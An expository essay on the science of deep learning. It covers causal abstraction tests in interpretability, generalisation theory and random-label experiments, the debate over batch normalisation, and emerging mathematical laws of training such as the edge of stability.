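Assigning a description to a level does not tell us whether it is true of a particular network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out a test that could. They treat both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The network, L, has a great many variables and the algorithm, H, has a few. A mapping τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another mapping ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the researchers allow,

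τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm. Both orders must give the same result, which mathematicians describe by saying that intervening and running commute with translating.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we hypothesize that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The network has two middle units with activations a = x + y and b = z, and its output is a + b. On the input (1, 2, 3), a is 3, b is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), a is 9, b is 6 and the output is 15. We then run the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace a with the 9 from the other run. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and it changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If we make the same change in the hypothesized algorithm,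 S becomes 9 and the result is also 12, so the hypothesis passes this test. If a had instead contained the sum of all three numbers, and the output had just copied it, the swap would have given 15 and the hypothesis would have failed.

A single match can be a coincidence. A network that computes y + z first and then adds x would also give 12 if we swapped its partial sum, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. With (4, 5, 7) as the second input, the hypothesis still predicts 12, but this network gives 1 + (5 + 7) = 13. Researchers therefore make many swaps with different inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's. For a task with two equally common answers, guessing would get about 50%.

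Real networks rarely have one unit for each variable in the algorithm. Suppose the middle units were u = S + 3z and v = S − z, with an output of (u + v)/2, which is still S + z. On (1, 2, 3), u is 12 and v is 0, and on (4, 5, 6) they are 27 and 3. Copying only u from the second run into the first gives an output of 13.5, and copying only v gives 7.5. The algorithm predicts 12, so neither unit is S. But (u + 3v)/4 always equals S, and (u − v)/4 always equals z. We can convert the activations into these coordinates, change S from 3 to 9, keep z at 3 and convert back. This makes u 18, v 6 and the output 12, as predicted. In a large network researchers don't know the right coordinates in advance, so they usually find them by gradient descent, which adjusts the mapping without changing the network's weights.

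Geiger and colleagues describe a real case of this. Psychologists sometimes show children or chimpanzees two pairs of objects and test whether they can tell if both pairs have the same relation. Two matching pairs count as alike, and so do two mismatched pairs. An obvious method is to decide "same" or "different" for each pair and then compare the answers. In a network trained on the task, researchers found no groups of units that carried these two intermediate answers, but rotating a layer's coordinates was enough to reveal the answers.

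The test can also allow an approximate match. Suppose a network follows this method except that it mistakes one pair of different shapes for a matching pair. An algorithm that included this exception would match the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may still explain more, because it lets us describe the exception as a mistake and may predict better. This is the same trade of accuracy for simplicity that Dennett described, but here we can measure how much accuracy is lost.

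### Matching any algorithm to any network

The mapping between network and algorithm is also the weak point of the test. Philosophers raised a similar problem about ordinary computers. Putnam argued in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, that if we may label the states of an object however we like, then a rock or a wall can be said to run any program. David Chalmers answered that an object runs a program only if it has separate parts that match the program's parts, with the right causal relations between them. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the requirement is not enough to solve the problem.

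Suppose the middle units of the adding network just pass on x, y and z, and the output unit adds all three at once. No unit holds a partial sum, but we can still describe x and y by their sum S and their difference D. On (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and D is −1. If we replace S with 9 and keep D, then x becomes 4 and y becomes 5. The output is 12, which matches the 9 + 3 we would expect if the network added x and y first. Every swap of this kind will match, and the same method works for y + z and x + z, so three competing hypotheses about what the network adds first would all score 100%. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not show where in the network a variable is represented.

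Sutter and colleagues' theorem is much more general. It covers any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, under a few conditions. There must be no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers, which is true of texts and digital images. In every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and every output must be reachable from some set of activations. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

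The proof relies on the mapping being unrestricted. Each input produces distinct activations, so the activations contain enough information to determine what the algorithm would answer after any swap. The mapping can compute that answer itself and convert the swapped state into activations that the rest of the network already turns into that answer, which is enough for the network to pass the test.

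Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice, using small reversible neural networks as mappings. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units on the task with two pairs. With linear mappings, which only rotate the coordinates, the accuracy for the obvious method dropped sharply in the third layer. With the more flexible mappings, it was nearly perfect in all layers. They then applied the flexible mappings to untrained networks with random weights, and the accuracy was still above 80%.

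The same result held for language models. In this task, a model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and must supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. The models had between 31 million and 410 million weights, and the two smallest never learned the task. Yet with flexible mappings, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy.

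In one experiment by Sutter and colleagues, a network was given three pairs and had to output yes if the middle pair matched and at least one of the outer pairs did too. It could check each outer pair together with the middle one and then combine the results, or check the middle pair once and combine that with a check on the outer two. Both methods always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained the network to use the first method, so they knew which one it had learned. In the layer where they had trained it to do this, linear mappings gave the first method a perfect score and the second about 75%. With flexible mappings the difference almost disappeared, so a researcher using them could not have told which method the network had learned.

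The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it. The flexible mappings could not fit every algorithm. An algorithm that simply copies the first object stayed at about 50% on the two-pairs task, apparently because the mappings were too small to learn such a complicated conversion.

### Restricting the mapping

An obvious response is to allow only linear mappings. One reason is that each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use information stored along a straight direction. The restriction also helped in the language experiment. The largest model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible mappings scored nearly 100% from the start. The score for linear mappings rose roughly as the model's performance did. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive, but said they could not formally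 justify preferring linear mappings.

Whether networks store information linearly is an open question. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that concepts often behave like approximately straight directions, though real networks seldom reach the ideal that simple theories predict. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that recorded each symbol's position by the size of the numbers they used for it, which a linear mapping would miss. When they wrote, they knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, possibly because researchers mostly search with linear tools.

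Linear mappings can also find relationships that are not in the model. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a language model that supposedly uses "is" after a man and "are" after a woman, which no competent model does. Suppose a number g in the model is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the model uses a plural verb whenever another number, n, is above zero. Every sentence is about one person, so n is −1. A linear mapping can use g and n − g as its coordinates. For the sentence about the man, g is −1 and n − g is 0. If we copy in g = 1 from the sentence about the woman and keep n − g at 0, n becomes 1 and the model writes "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the two are not connected in the model.

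The same paper tests a less artificial case. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the right-hand column, and researchers had suggested that the language model Llama 3.1 might do so too. If it does, inserting "no carry" from another sum should change its answer from 91 to 81. Researchers had not managed to produce this effect with rotations alone. Sutter and colleagues allowed slightly more freedom, a linear adjustment of two coordinates after the rotation, and the swaps worked well. But when they deleted those two coordinates from the model, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. If the model stored its carries there, it should have got many sums wrong. This is strong evidence that it doesn't, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

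*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the mappings further, to linear ones that cannot magnify anything. This would rule out some tricks but not all. Sutter and colleagues proved that false features can also arise with rotations, which never magnify, though only under stricter conditions.

Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a mapping between the two gives us complete control over the network, however strange the mapping looks. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behavior. We almost always want to know what a network will do with inputs that nobody has tried. A model with a general method for deciding whether a price lies between two numbers, for example, should still work when the prices are in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. A mapping tailored to one set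 of examples gives us no reason to expect the model to do so.

An experiment in the 2025 paper supports them. When Sutter and colleagues tested their mappings on names that had not been used to fit them, the mappings no longer matched the untrained language model. For the trained model, flexible mappings still scored 100% and linear ones did reasonably well. The test therefore distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not. But new examples are not a complete safeguard, because the false carry feature also worked on sums that Sutter and colleagues had held out for testing.

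Temperature also depends on a mapping, which turns the energies of many molecules into one number. Physicists trust it because they calculate the average in the same way for every gas. If they could choose a new formula for each tank, any law about temperature would fit any gas and explain nothing. The mapping objection shows that a high swapping score is weak evidence by itself. A researcher who fixes a simple kind of mapping beforehand, tests it on new kinds of input and checks that the network needs the variable has much stronger evidence.

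### Whether a short account has to exist

Everything so far assumes that there is a simpler description to find, and Stephen Wolfram doubts that there usually is. He calls a process "computationally irreducible" if nobody can predict its outcome much faster than by running it. His standard examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Some of the 256 possible rules produce simple stripes, but Rule 30 produces a pattern so irregular that nobody has found a shortcut for predicting the colours in its central column.

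In a 2024 essay on minimal models of machine learning, Wolfram replaced neural networks with systems of this kind. He made random changes to their rules and kept each change that did not make the results worse. The systems learned simple tasks this way, such as growing a pattern that dies out after a chosen number of steps, but he could not find anything he recognised as a mechanism in how they did it. He compared machine learning to building a wall from irregular stones instead of bricks, where the builder keeps whichever stones happen to fit and there is no general reason why a particular stone is where it is. Wolfram concluded that we should not expect a short explanation of how a trained network works, though he allowed that there may be "pockets" of simplicity.

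His experiments show that a system can learn a task without using a method that a person would recognise. He did not see a simpler description of what the system does, but one may still exist. He also treats two different difficulties as one. Rule 30 takes one line to write down, and is difficult because of the number of steps. A language model produces a single token in a fixed number of layers, but the description of those layers is enormously long. Irreducibility is a more direct obstacle to predicting a long training run, or a long text in which every token depends on the ones before, than to explaining a single token.

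The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld gave a more general answer in papers from 2004 and 2006. They divided the cells of an automaton into blocks, used a fixed table to replace each block with a single cell, and looked for a rule that the new cells would obey. Running the original automaton for several steps and then simplifying had to give the same result as simplifying first and then running the new rule. This is a commuting condition like the one for causal abstraction, but without the interventions. Using the same small table for every block also prevents the mapping from doing the computation that the new rule is supposed to do.

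Under Rule 146, for example, a cell will be black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The patterns look disorderly. But we can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block full if all three are black. Three steps later, a block is full only if it and the blocks on both sides were full at the start. A stretch of ten full blocks therefore shrinks to eight after three steps and disappears after fifteen, and we can predict this without working out the colour of any cell.

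Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications for 240 of the 256 rules. One of the 240 was rule 110, which can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, so there can be no general shortcut for predicting it in full detail. They found no simplification for the other 16, including rule 30, and suspected that they needed more computing power. Their result refutes the argument that a system that is irreducible in detail cannot have simple laws at a higher level.

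These laws may not describe what we want to know. Under rule 146, a block is full after three steps only if nine particular cells were black at the start. In a row of random cells, the chance of that is 1 in 512, so almost no blocks are full. The simplified rule is exactly right, but it leaves out nearly all of the disorderly pattern that made the automaton interesting. A simple law about a neural network could likewise be true but not help us predict whether a chatbot will lie.

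Networks are also harder to simplify than these automata because each connection has its own weight, whereas an automaton uses the same rule everywhere. Nobody can search through all the ways of grouping a trillion weights. But networks are trained on highly structured data, so Wolfram's pockets of simplicity may be more common in them than among rules in general. Only experiments on networks can show how common they are. Researchers have already found some, including several circuits whose steps they can follow and formulas that predict a network's average loss from its size.

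## From proofs about learning to experiments on networks

Theorists were trying to explain generalisation by proof long before anyone trained a large network. They looked for conditions under which low error on the training examples guarantees low error on new ones. Deep networks generalise without meeting those conditions, which has pushed much of the field towards experiments.

### What the classical theory guarantees

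*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the classical theory with an example about mangoes. A shopper who has tasted a sample of mangoes wants to predict from colour and softness whether other mangoes will be good. Each mango is a point in a square, with colour along one side and softness along the other, and a prediction rule marks part of the square as "good". The rule's training error is the share of the sample it gets wrong. Its test error is the share it would get wrong among all the mangoes the shopper might buy. The theory assumes that the sample is drawn at random from those same mangoes.

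If the shopper picks a rule before tasting anything, the sample works like an opinion poll. With m mangoes, the chance that the training error and the test error differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For 1,000 mangoes and a difference of 5 percentage points, that is about 1.3%. But a shopper who tastes first and then picks the rule that fits best may end up with one that fits by luck. To rule this out, theorists require that no rule in the whole collection be misleading. With N rules, the chance that at least one misleads is at most N times as large. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

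test error ≤ training error + √(ln(2N/δ) / 2m).

This is called a uniform convergence bound because it holds for all the rules at once. With 10,000 mangoes and a δ of 5%, the added term is 2.3 percentage points for a thousand rules and only 3.0 for a million.

Infinitely many straight lines can divide a square, so theorists replace N with a measure of how flexible the collection is, called its capacity. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points in a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a collection can have infinite capacity with only one adjustable number, as the sine curves sin(αx) do. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that, for questions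 with two possible answers, a uniform convergence guarantee exists exactly when the capacity is finite.

The guarantee holds for any source of mangoes, but it only makes the training error a reliable guide to the error on new mangoes, and both may be high. If the good mangoes form a ring in the middle of the square, no straight line separates them well from the bad ones. The collection of rules has to be rich enough to contain a good rule and limited enough for the training error to be reliable. Engineers often start with a rich collection and penalise complicated rules, a practice called regularisation. One form of it, weight decay, pulls all the weights towards zero during training.

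For a neural network, the collection contains every possible setting of the weights. A network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of about 53 million settings. With 50,000 training examples, the formula above limits the test error to the training error plus about 1,900 percentage points. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because it is true but useless when no error can exceed 100%.

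### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, makes it very unlikely that gradient descent only ever reaches a small, low-capacity part of that collection. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with 50,000 training images. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained ordinary networks without changing any settings.

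A network with 1.65 million weights learned all 50,000 random labels, but it classified only 9.78% of test images correctly, about as many as guessing would. Trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image, and it classified 85.75% of test images correctly. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a bigger network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Networks could even fit images made of random pixels. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small factor.

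The two CIFAR-10 runs differed only in their labels, so the network's size, layout and training rule cannot by themselves explain why the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points in one and 90 in the other. Another classical measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is defined by how well a collection of prediction rules can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues had more or less measured it directly, and it was close to its maximum.

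Regularisation was not the main reason the networks generalised either. The 85.75% came from a run without explicit regularisation, and adding weight decay and randomly cropped copies of the images raised it only to 89.05%. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80% without regularisation. But random guessing would give 0.1%, so the network still kept most of its ability to generalise.

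None of this contradicts the classical theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorems give conditions for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data. A very flexible network can do well on photographs without such a guarantee. The experiment did refute the explanation that networks generalise because their capacity is low or because engineers penalise complexity.

Networks trained on random labels do more than memorise them, though. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that they also pick up some properties of the images. This can help when researchers then train the same network on new images with real labels. The earlier training can also hurt, because it makes the later layers too specialised.

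### Bounds that grow with more data

After the random-label experiment, many theorists looked for bounds that cover only the networks that training tends to reach, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that these bounds can get worse as the data increase. They trained five-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. Quadrupling the number of examples cut test errors by almost half but made two well-known bounds more than two and a half times as large. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

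Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that in some cases no choice of collection can help. In their simplest example, each input has a few coordinates that depend on its class and many that are pure noise. Training amounts to adding up the examples, so the classifier has a useful part and a noisy part, which is the sum of all the noise in its training data. Suppose we score each answer by adding the contributions of the two parts, so that a positive total means the answer is correct. The useful part always contributes 4. On a training example, the noisy part contributes about 32, because it includes that example's own noise. If there are a thousand noisy coordinates for every training example, the noisy part's contribution on a new example is zero on average and usually between −2 and 2. The total is therefore nearly always positive, so the classifier generalises.

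If the noise in every training example is reversed, the total becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed sample was just as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound must hold for every classifier in the collection on all but a small share of samples, and that share is too small to exclude all the reversed ones. The bound therefore has to allow for a classifier that has almost no test error but gets an entire sample wrong, so the bound is close to 100%. This is true even if the collection contains only classifiers that training actually produces, all of which generalise.

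The same thing happened in a network with 100,000 hidden units that Nagarajan and Kolter trained to tell apart points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified all of them. They suspect that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training examples. These irregularities cause almost no errors on new data but make the bound useless.

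Their result applies only to proofs that bound the difference between the two errors in both directions, as existing techniques do. Uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

### Ranking networks by experiment

A bound that is far too high could still be useful if it rose and fell with the real error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 proposed measures this way. The researchers picked three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. They aimed to stop every network at the same training loss. Including repeated runs and a second image dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

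They then checked whether each measure ranked the networks correctly by the gap between training and test error. A measure scores 1 if it puts every pair of networks in the right order, −1 if it puts every pair in the wrong order, and 0 if it does no better than chance. The number of weights scored −0.175, so networks with more weights were slightly more likely to have smaller gaps. A bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input scored −0.537, which means it put more than three-quarters of the pairs in the wrong order. The best results came from measures of sharpness, which is high if small changes to the weights cause errors on the training data. One of these measures scored 0.484, which means it put about 74% of the pairs in the right order.

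A measure can do well in such a test even if it is unrelated to the cause. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and was otherwise random, would score 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. In this second test, the depth measure dropped to 0.11, while the sharpness measure scored 0.516.

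Averages can also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from the same set and looked for the conditions in which each did worst. Every measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, describe a more basic problem. The path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output, had been among the better measures in the earlier tests. They trained networks to recognise pictures of clothing. With ordinary gradient descent (with momentum), the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data. When they switched to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, it was near 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. Reducing Adam's learning rate to a tenth brought it back to at least 100,000. The test error barely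 changed across these millionfold differences, so the path norm can hardly explain generalisation.

### Whether the old theory was enough

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorists had been using the wrong part of the classical theory. Older bounds exist that do not depend on the size of the collection. Before looking at the data, one gives every rule h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

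test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

If each of N rules has a weight of 1/N, this is nearly the same as the earlier formula. But we can give simpler rules more weight, for example by halving the weight for every extra bit needed to store a rule. With these weights, a network that fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and can be compressed to 1,000 bytes has a test error of at most 24%, with a δ of 5%. This bound does not depend on how many other networks were possible.

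This bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. A network that fits random labels can reproduce them from the images, so it generally cannot be compressed below the size of the labels, which is about 166,000 bits for 50,000 random choices among ten classes. The added term is then more than 100%, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. For real labels, Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who proved with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

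Wilson also shows that models other than deep networks can fit noise and still generalise well. One is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also pass through every point of pure noise. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, reproduce the experiments in which Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. Wilson calls this combination of flexibility and a preference for simple solutions a "soft inductive bias". He doubts that gradient descent is the main source of this bias in networks. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew random weights until they found some with a low training loss, and these networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. If so, the settings that fit the data and generalise must vastly outnumber those that only fit.

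Zhang and Louis doubt that the compression bounds explain much. A heavily compressed network makes many mistakes even on its training images, and these mistakes account for much of the bound's value. The part meant to measure complexity barely changed as the amount of data grew. They think such a bound may depend more on the method of compression than on why the original network generalises. They prefer a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data. It correctly ranked three sets of images by difficulty, but it cannot reflect the choice of training method or the features that a network learns.

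Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the appeal to simplicity. The number of bits needed to describe a network depends on the encoding, so choosing an encoding already involves an assumption about which networks are likely to be good. And the bound is low only if networks that fit real data happen to be compressible. Wilson agrees that this needs explaining, and calls it an open question why larger networks seem easier to compress. He is right that the random-label experiment did not require an entirely new theory of generalisation. The old theory explains why a compressible network generalises, but not why training on photographs produces a compressible network. The answer depends on what photographs are like and what networks do with them, which researchers can only find out by measuring.

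### Alchemy and engineering

Gal (2015), in *The Science of Deep Learning*, had already proposed studying networks this way. He compared deep learning to making fire by rubbing sticks together. People can get a hotter fire by trying different kinds of wood without learning why fire is hot. He suggested treating techniques that work for unknown reasons as natural phenomena, and testing any explanation of them by trying to falsify its predictions.

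Gal's own example was dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. His explanation of it, based on probability theory, implied that a network that reads a sequence step by step should have the same units switched off at every step, which was not how others had been doing it. Early tests supported him, and he asked readers to suggest experiments that might prove him wrong. He distinguished attempts to disprove a hypothesis from negative results that don't test one. For example, someone had recently found that a technique called batch normalisation failed in certain networks, but no hypothesis had predicted that it would work, so there was nothing to revise.

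The argument became public in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, the field's largest conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi delivered their acceptance speech, which said that machine learning had become alchemy. They granted that alchemists had made real discoveries, in metallurgy and glass-making for example, but alchemists had also believed they could turn lead into gold. Rahimi described engineers whose model's error rate had jumped from under 25% to almost 100% because someone on another team had changed how a piece of software rounded numbers. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs but not for systems used in health care. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would help people understand what they were using, rather than more difficult mathematics.

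Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineering had often come before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also complained that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than a decade, even though they worked well in practice, partly because nobody could prove that training them would succeed. He compared giving up a useful method for lack of theory to looking for lost keys under a street light.

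LeCun's history supports using techniques before anyone understands them, which Rahimi had not opposed. It also fits Gal's proposal, because the science of heat grew partly out of studying engines that already worked. LeCun and Rahimi disagreed about how much effort the field should put into explanation, and whether its existing explanations were any good. Rahimi's main example of a bad explanation was about batch normalisation.

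### The case of batch normalisation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015, and it soon became a standard part of image networks. Gradient descent usually works through the data in small batches. For each unit, batch normalisation subtracts the average activation across the batch and divides by the standard deviation, so activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. It then multiplies each result by one adjustable number and adds another. Networks with batch normalisation train faster and often generalise a little better.

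Ioffe and Szegedy explained this by "internal covariate shift". Each layer learns from the output of the layers before it, but those layers are changing too, so its inputs keep shifting. In their account, batch normalisation helps by keeping the inputs steady. Many people accepted this, but *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) points out that the original paper did not define the shift precisely, which makes the explanation hard to refute. According to *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt had objected that nobody had rigorously shown that the shift was why the technique worked.

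Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by adding the shift back. They trained one image network without batch normalisation, one with it, and a third with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The average and spread of the noise changed at every step, so each layer's inputs were less steady than in the first network. If steady inputs explained the benefit, the third network should have lost it, but it trained almost as well as the second and clearly better than the first. Adding the same amount of noise to the first network stopped it from training at all.

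"Shift" could be defined as something other than a change in average and spread, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much the gradient for one layer changes when the earlier layers are updated. If batch normalisation reduced this kind of shift, the gradient should change less with it. The gradient changed about as much as it did without batch normalisation, or more. In a simplified 25-layer network without the usual fixed functions, there was almost no shift during ordinary training and a great deal with batch normalisation, but the network still trained much better with batch normalisation.

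Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. The slope at the current weights is a poor guide for gradient descent if it changes abruptly nearby. Santurkar and colleagues followed the direction of the gradient and measured how quickly the slope changed. Early in training, the gradient was up to about a hundred times more stable with batch normalisation, which would explain why engineers can take larger steps with it. They also proved that batch normalisation smooths the loss under certain conditions. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) likewise describes the effect as holding in certain situations, for instance when the batch is not too large.

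The evidence against the explanation most people had given for batch normalisation's benefit is stronger than the evidence for the new one. Santurkar and colleagues increased the shift and found that it made little difference, but they did not make the loss rough again while leaving batch normalisation in place. Other ways of normalising that they tried also smoothed the loss and sped up training, even though the layers' inputs shifted more than they did without normalisation. These results fit their explanation but don't rule out others. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* attributes the benefit to separating the length of a set of weights from its direction, so that training can adjust each on its own.

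### An unusual experimental science

Experiments like these now have their own workshops. NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) hosted one in 2024, and ICLR, another of the field's main conferences, hosted one in 2026. According to the description of the ICLR workshop, *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (Sci4DL)*, theorems about deep learning have so far applied only to overly simplified settings. The organisers want to complement proofs with controlled experiments that can confirm or refute existing theories. They also hope to bring together researchers scattered over several subfields.

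Training runs are easy to repeat and record, so the research can also be quick. Gal observed that one person can propose an explanation, derive a prediction and test it within a day, whereas physics needs separate specialists for theory and experiment. Random labels are an easy control to set up, and interpretability researchers use random networks for a similar purpose.

Experiments that take little computing are also easy to do badly. A new technique often looks better than an old one because its inventors spent more time tuning it than they spent on the old one. In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom gave several designs for language models the same automatic tuning, and a standard design from the 1990s performed better than the newer ones. Santurkar and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for the best learning rate for each kind of network.

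Researchers who can run an experiment a hundred times can report only the runs that worked, and even honest researchers can mislead themselves if they do too few runs. In a 2018 study, Peter Henderson and colleagues ran the same trial-and-error learning program ten times, changing only the random numbers it used. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the averages looked as if they came from two different methods. Zhang and Louis want anyone who proposes a new measure of generalisation to report how it responds to a different learning rate, harder data and further training after the network already fits every example. This would make it harder to publish only the favourable cases.

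The systems change faster than researchers can explain them. Nearly all the experiments described here used small image classifiers, which go through the same pictures many times until they fit them perfectly. Large language models mostly use other kinds of normalisation and, as Wilson notes, often do not have more weights than training examples, so the question of why a network generalises after memorising its data may not arise for them in the same form. These models are also far too expensive to train thousands of times with small variations, so researchers usually have to experiment on smaller ones and check separately whether the results hold at full size.

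## Mathematical laws of training

Results from small networks are more useful if they follow a formula that also holds for large ones. Simon and colleagues think that researchers have begun to find such formulas, and that these will develop into a physics of training, which they call learning mechanics. This theory would treat training as the motion of the weights through the space of possible settings, where the gradient acts as a force and the weights come to rest where the loss is low. It would predict typical behavior, whereas the classical bounds on test error had to cover the worst case.

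Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly and simplify others by treating them as infinitely large. A few overall quantities, such as the average loss, obey short formulas. Theorists have also worked out the effects of some training settings. For example, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often leaves training nearly unchanged. Finally, very different networks often behave alike, which suggests that their behaviour doesn't depend on every detail.

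They also set seven aims for learning mechanics. It should start from the basic description of training, make mathematical statements, and give predictions that simple experiments can check. It should cover the training process, the network's internal activity and its final weights in a single account. It should be simple enough to give people insight, useful to engineers, and explicit about where it stops working.

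Training can be solved exactly for some deep linear networks, which leave out the fixed function in each unit. The smallest example is the two-weight network w₂w₁x. Suppose the input is 1, the target is s, the weights start out equal and small, and the training steps are tiny. The product u = w₂w₁ then grows at a rate of 2u(s − u), slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. In 2014 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed that a large deep linear network with suitable starting weights behaves like many copies of this one. Each copy learns one pattern in the data, and s is the strength of that pattern, so the network learns strong patterns first. A network learning about living things, for example, will tend to separate plants from animals before it separates birds from fish. Ordinary networks also often learn simple things before complicated ones, but nobody has solved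 them exactly. The case for learning mechanics therefore depends mostly on what researchers have found about realistic networks.

### The edge of stability

In the one-weight network, a step with learning rate η multiplies the error, w − 3, by 1 − 4η. The 4 is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope increases with w. With a learning rate of 0.45, the factor is −0.8. The error changes sign at every step but shrinks, so w goes from 1 to 4.6 to 1.72 and approaches 3. With a learning rate of 0.55, the factor is −1.2, so w goes from 1 to 5.4 to 0.12 and moves further from 3 at each step. In general, if the curvature is S, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηS, so the error grows whenever S is above 2/η.

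The loss of a large network curves by different amounts in different directions. Its sharpness is its curvature in the direction where it curves most (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). If the curvature in each direction stayed the same as the weights changed, a sharpness above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, would make the weights swing more and more widely in the direction of greatest curvature, even if training went well in all the others. The traditional advice was therefore to keep the learning rate low enough to avoid this.

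Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training neural networks on the whole training set at every step. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to rise, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it passed 2/η, the weights began to swing increasingly widely and the loss jumped, just as the calculation predicts. But training continued without collapsing. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss went up and down from step to step while falling over longer periods. They call this the edge of stability and found it in several kinds of image network and a small language model.

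They also tested the limit by changing it. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness of one network stopped rising at about 200. When they cut the learning rate by a third, the sharpness immediately began to rise again, and it stopped at the new limit of 300.

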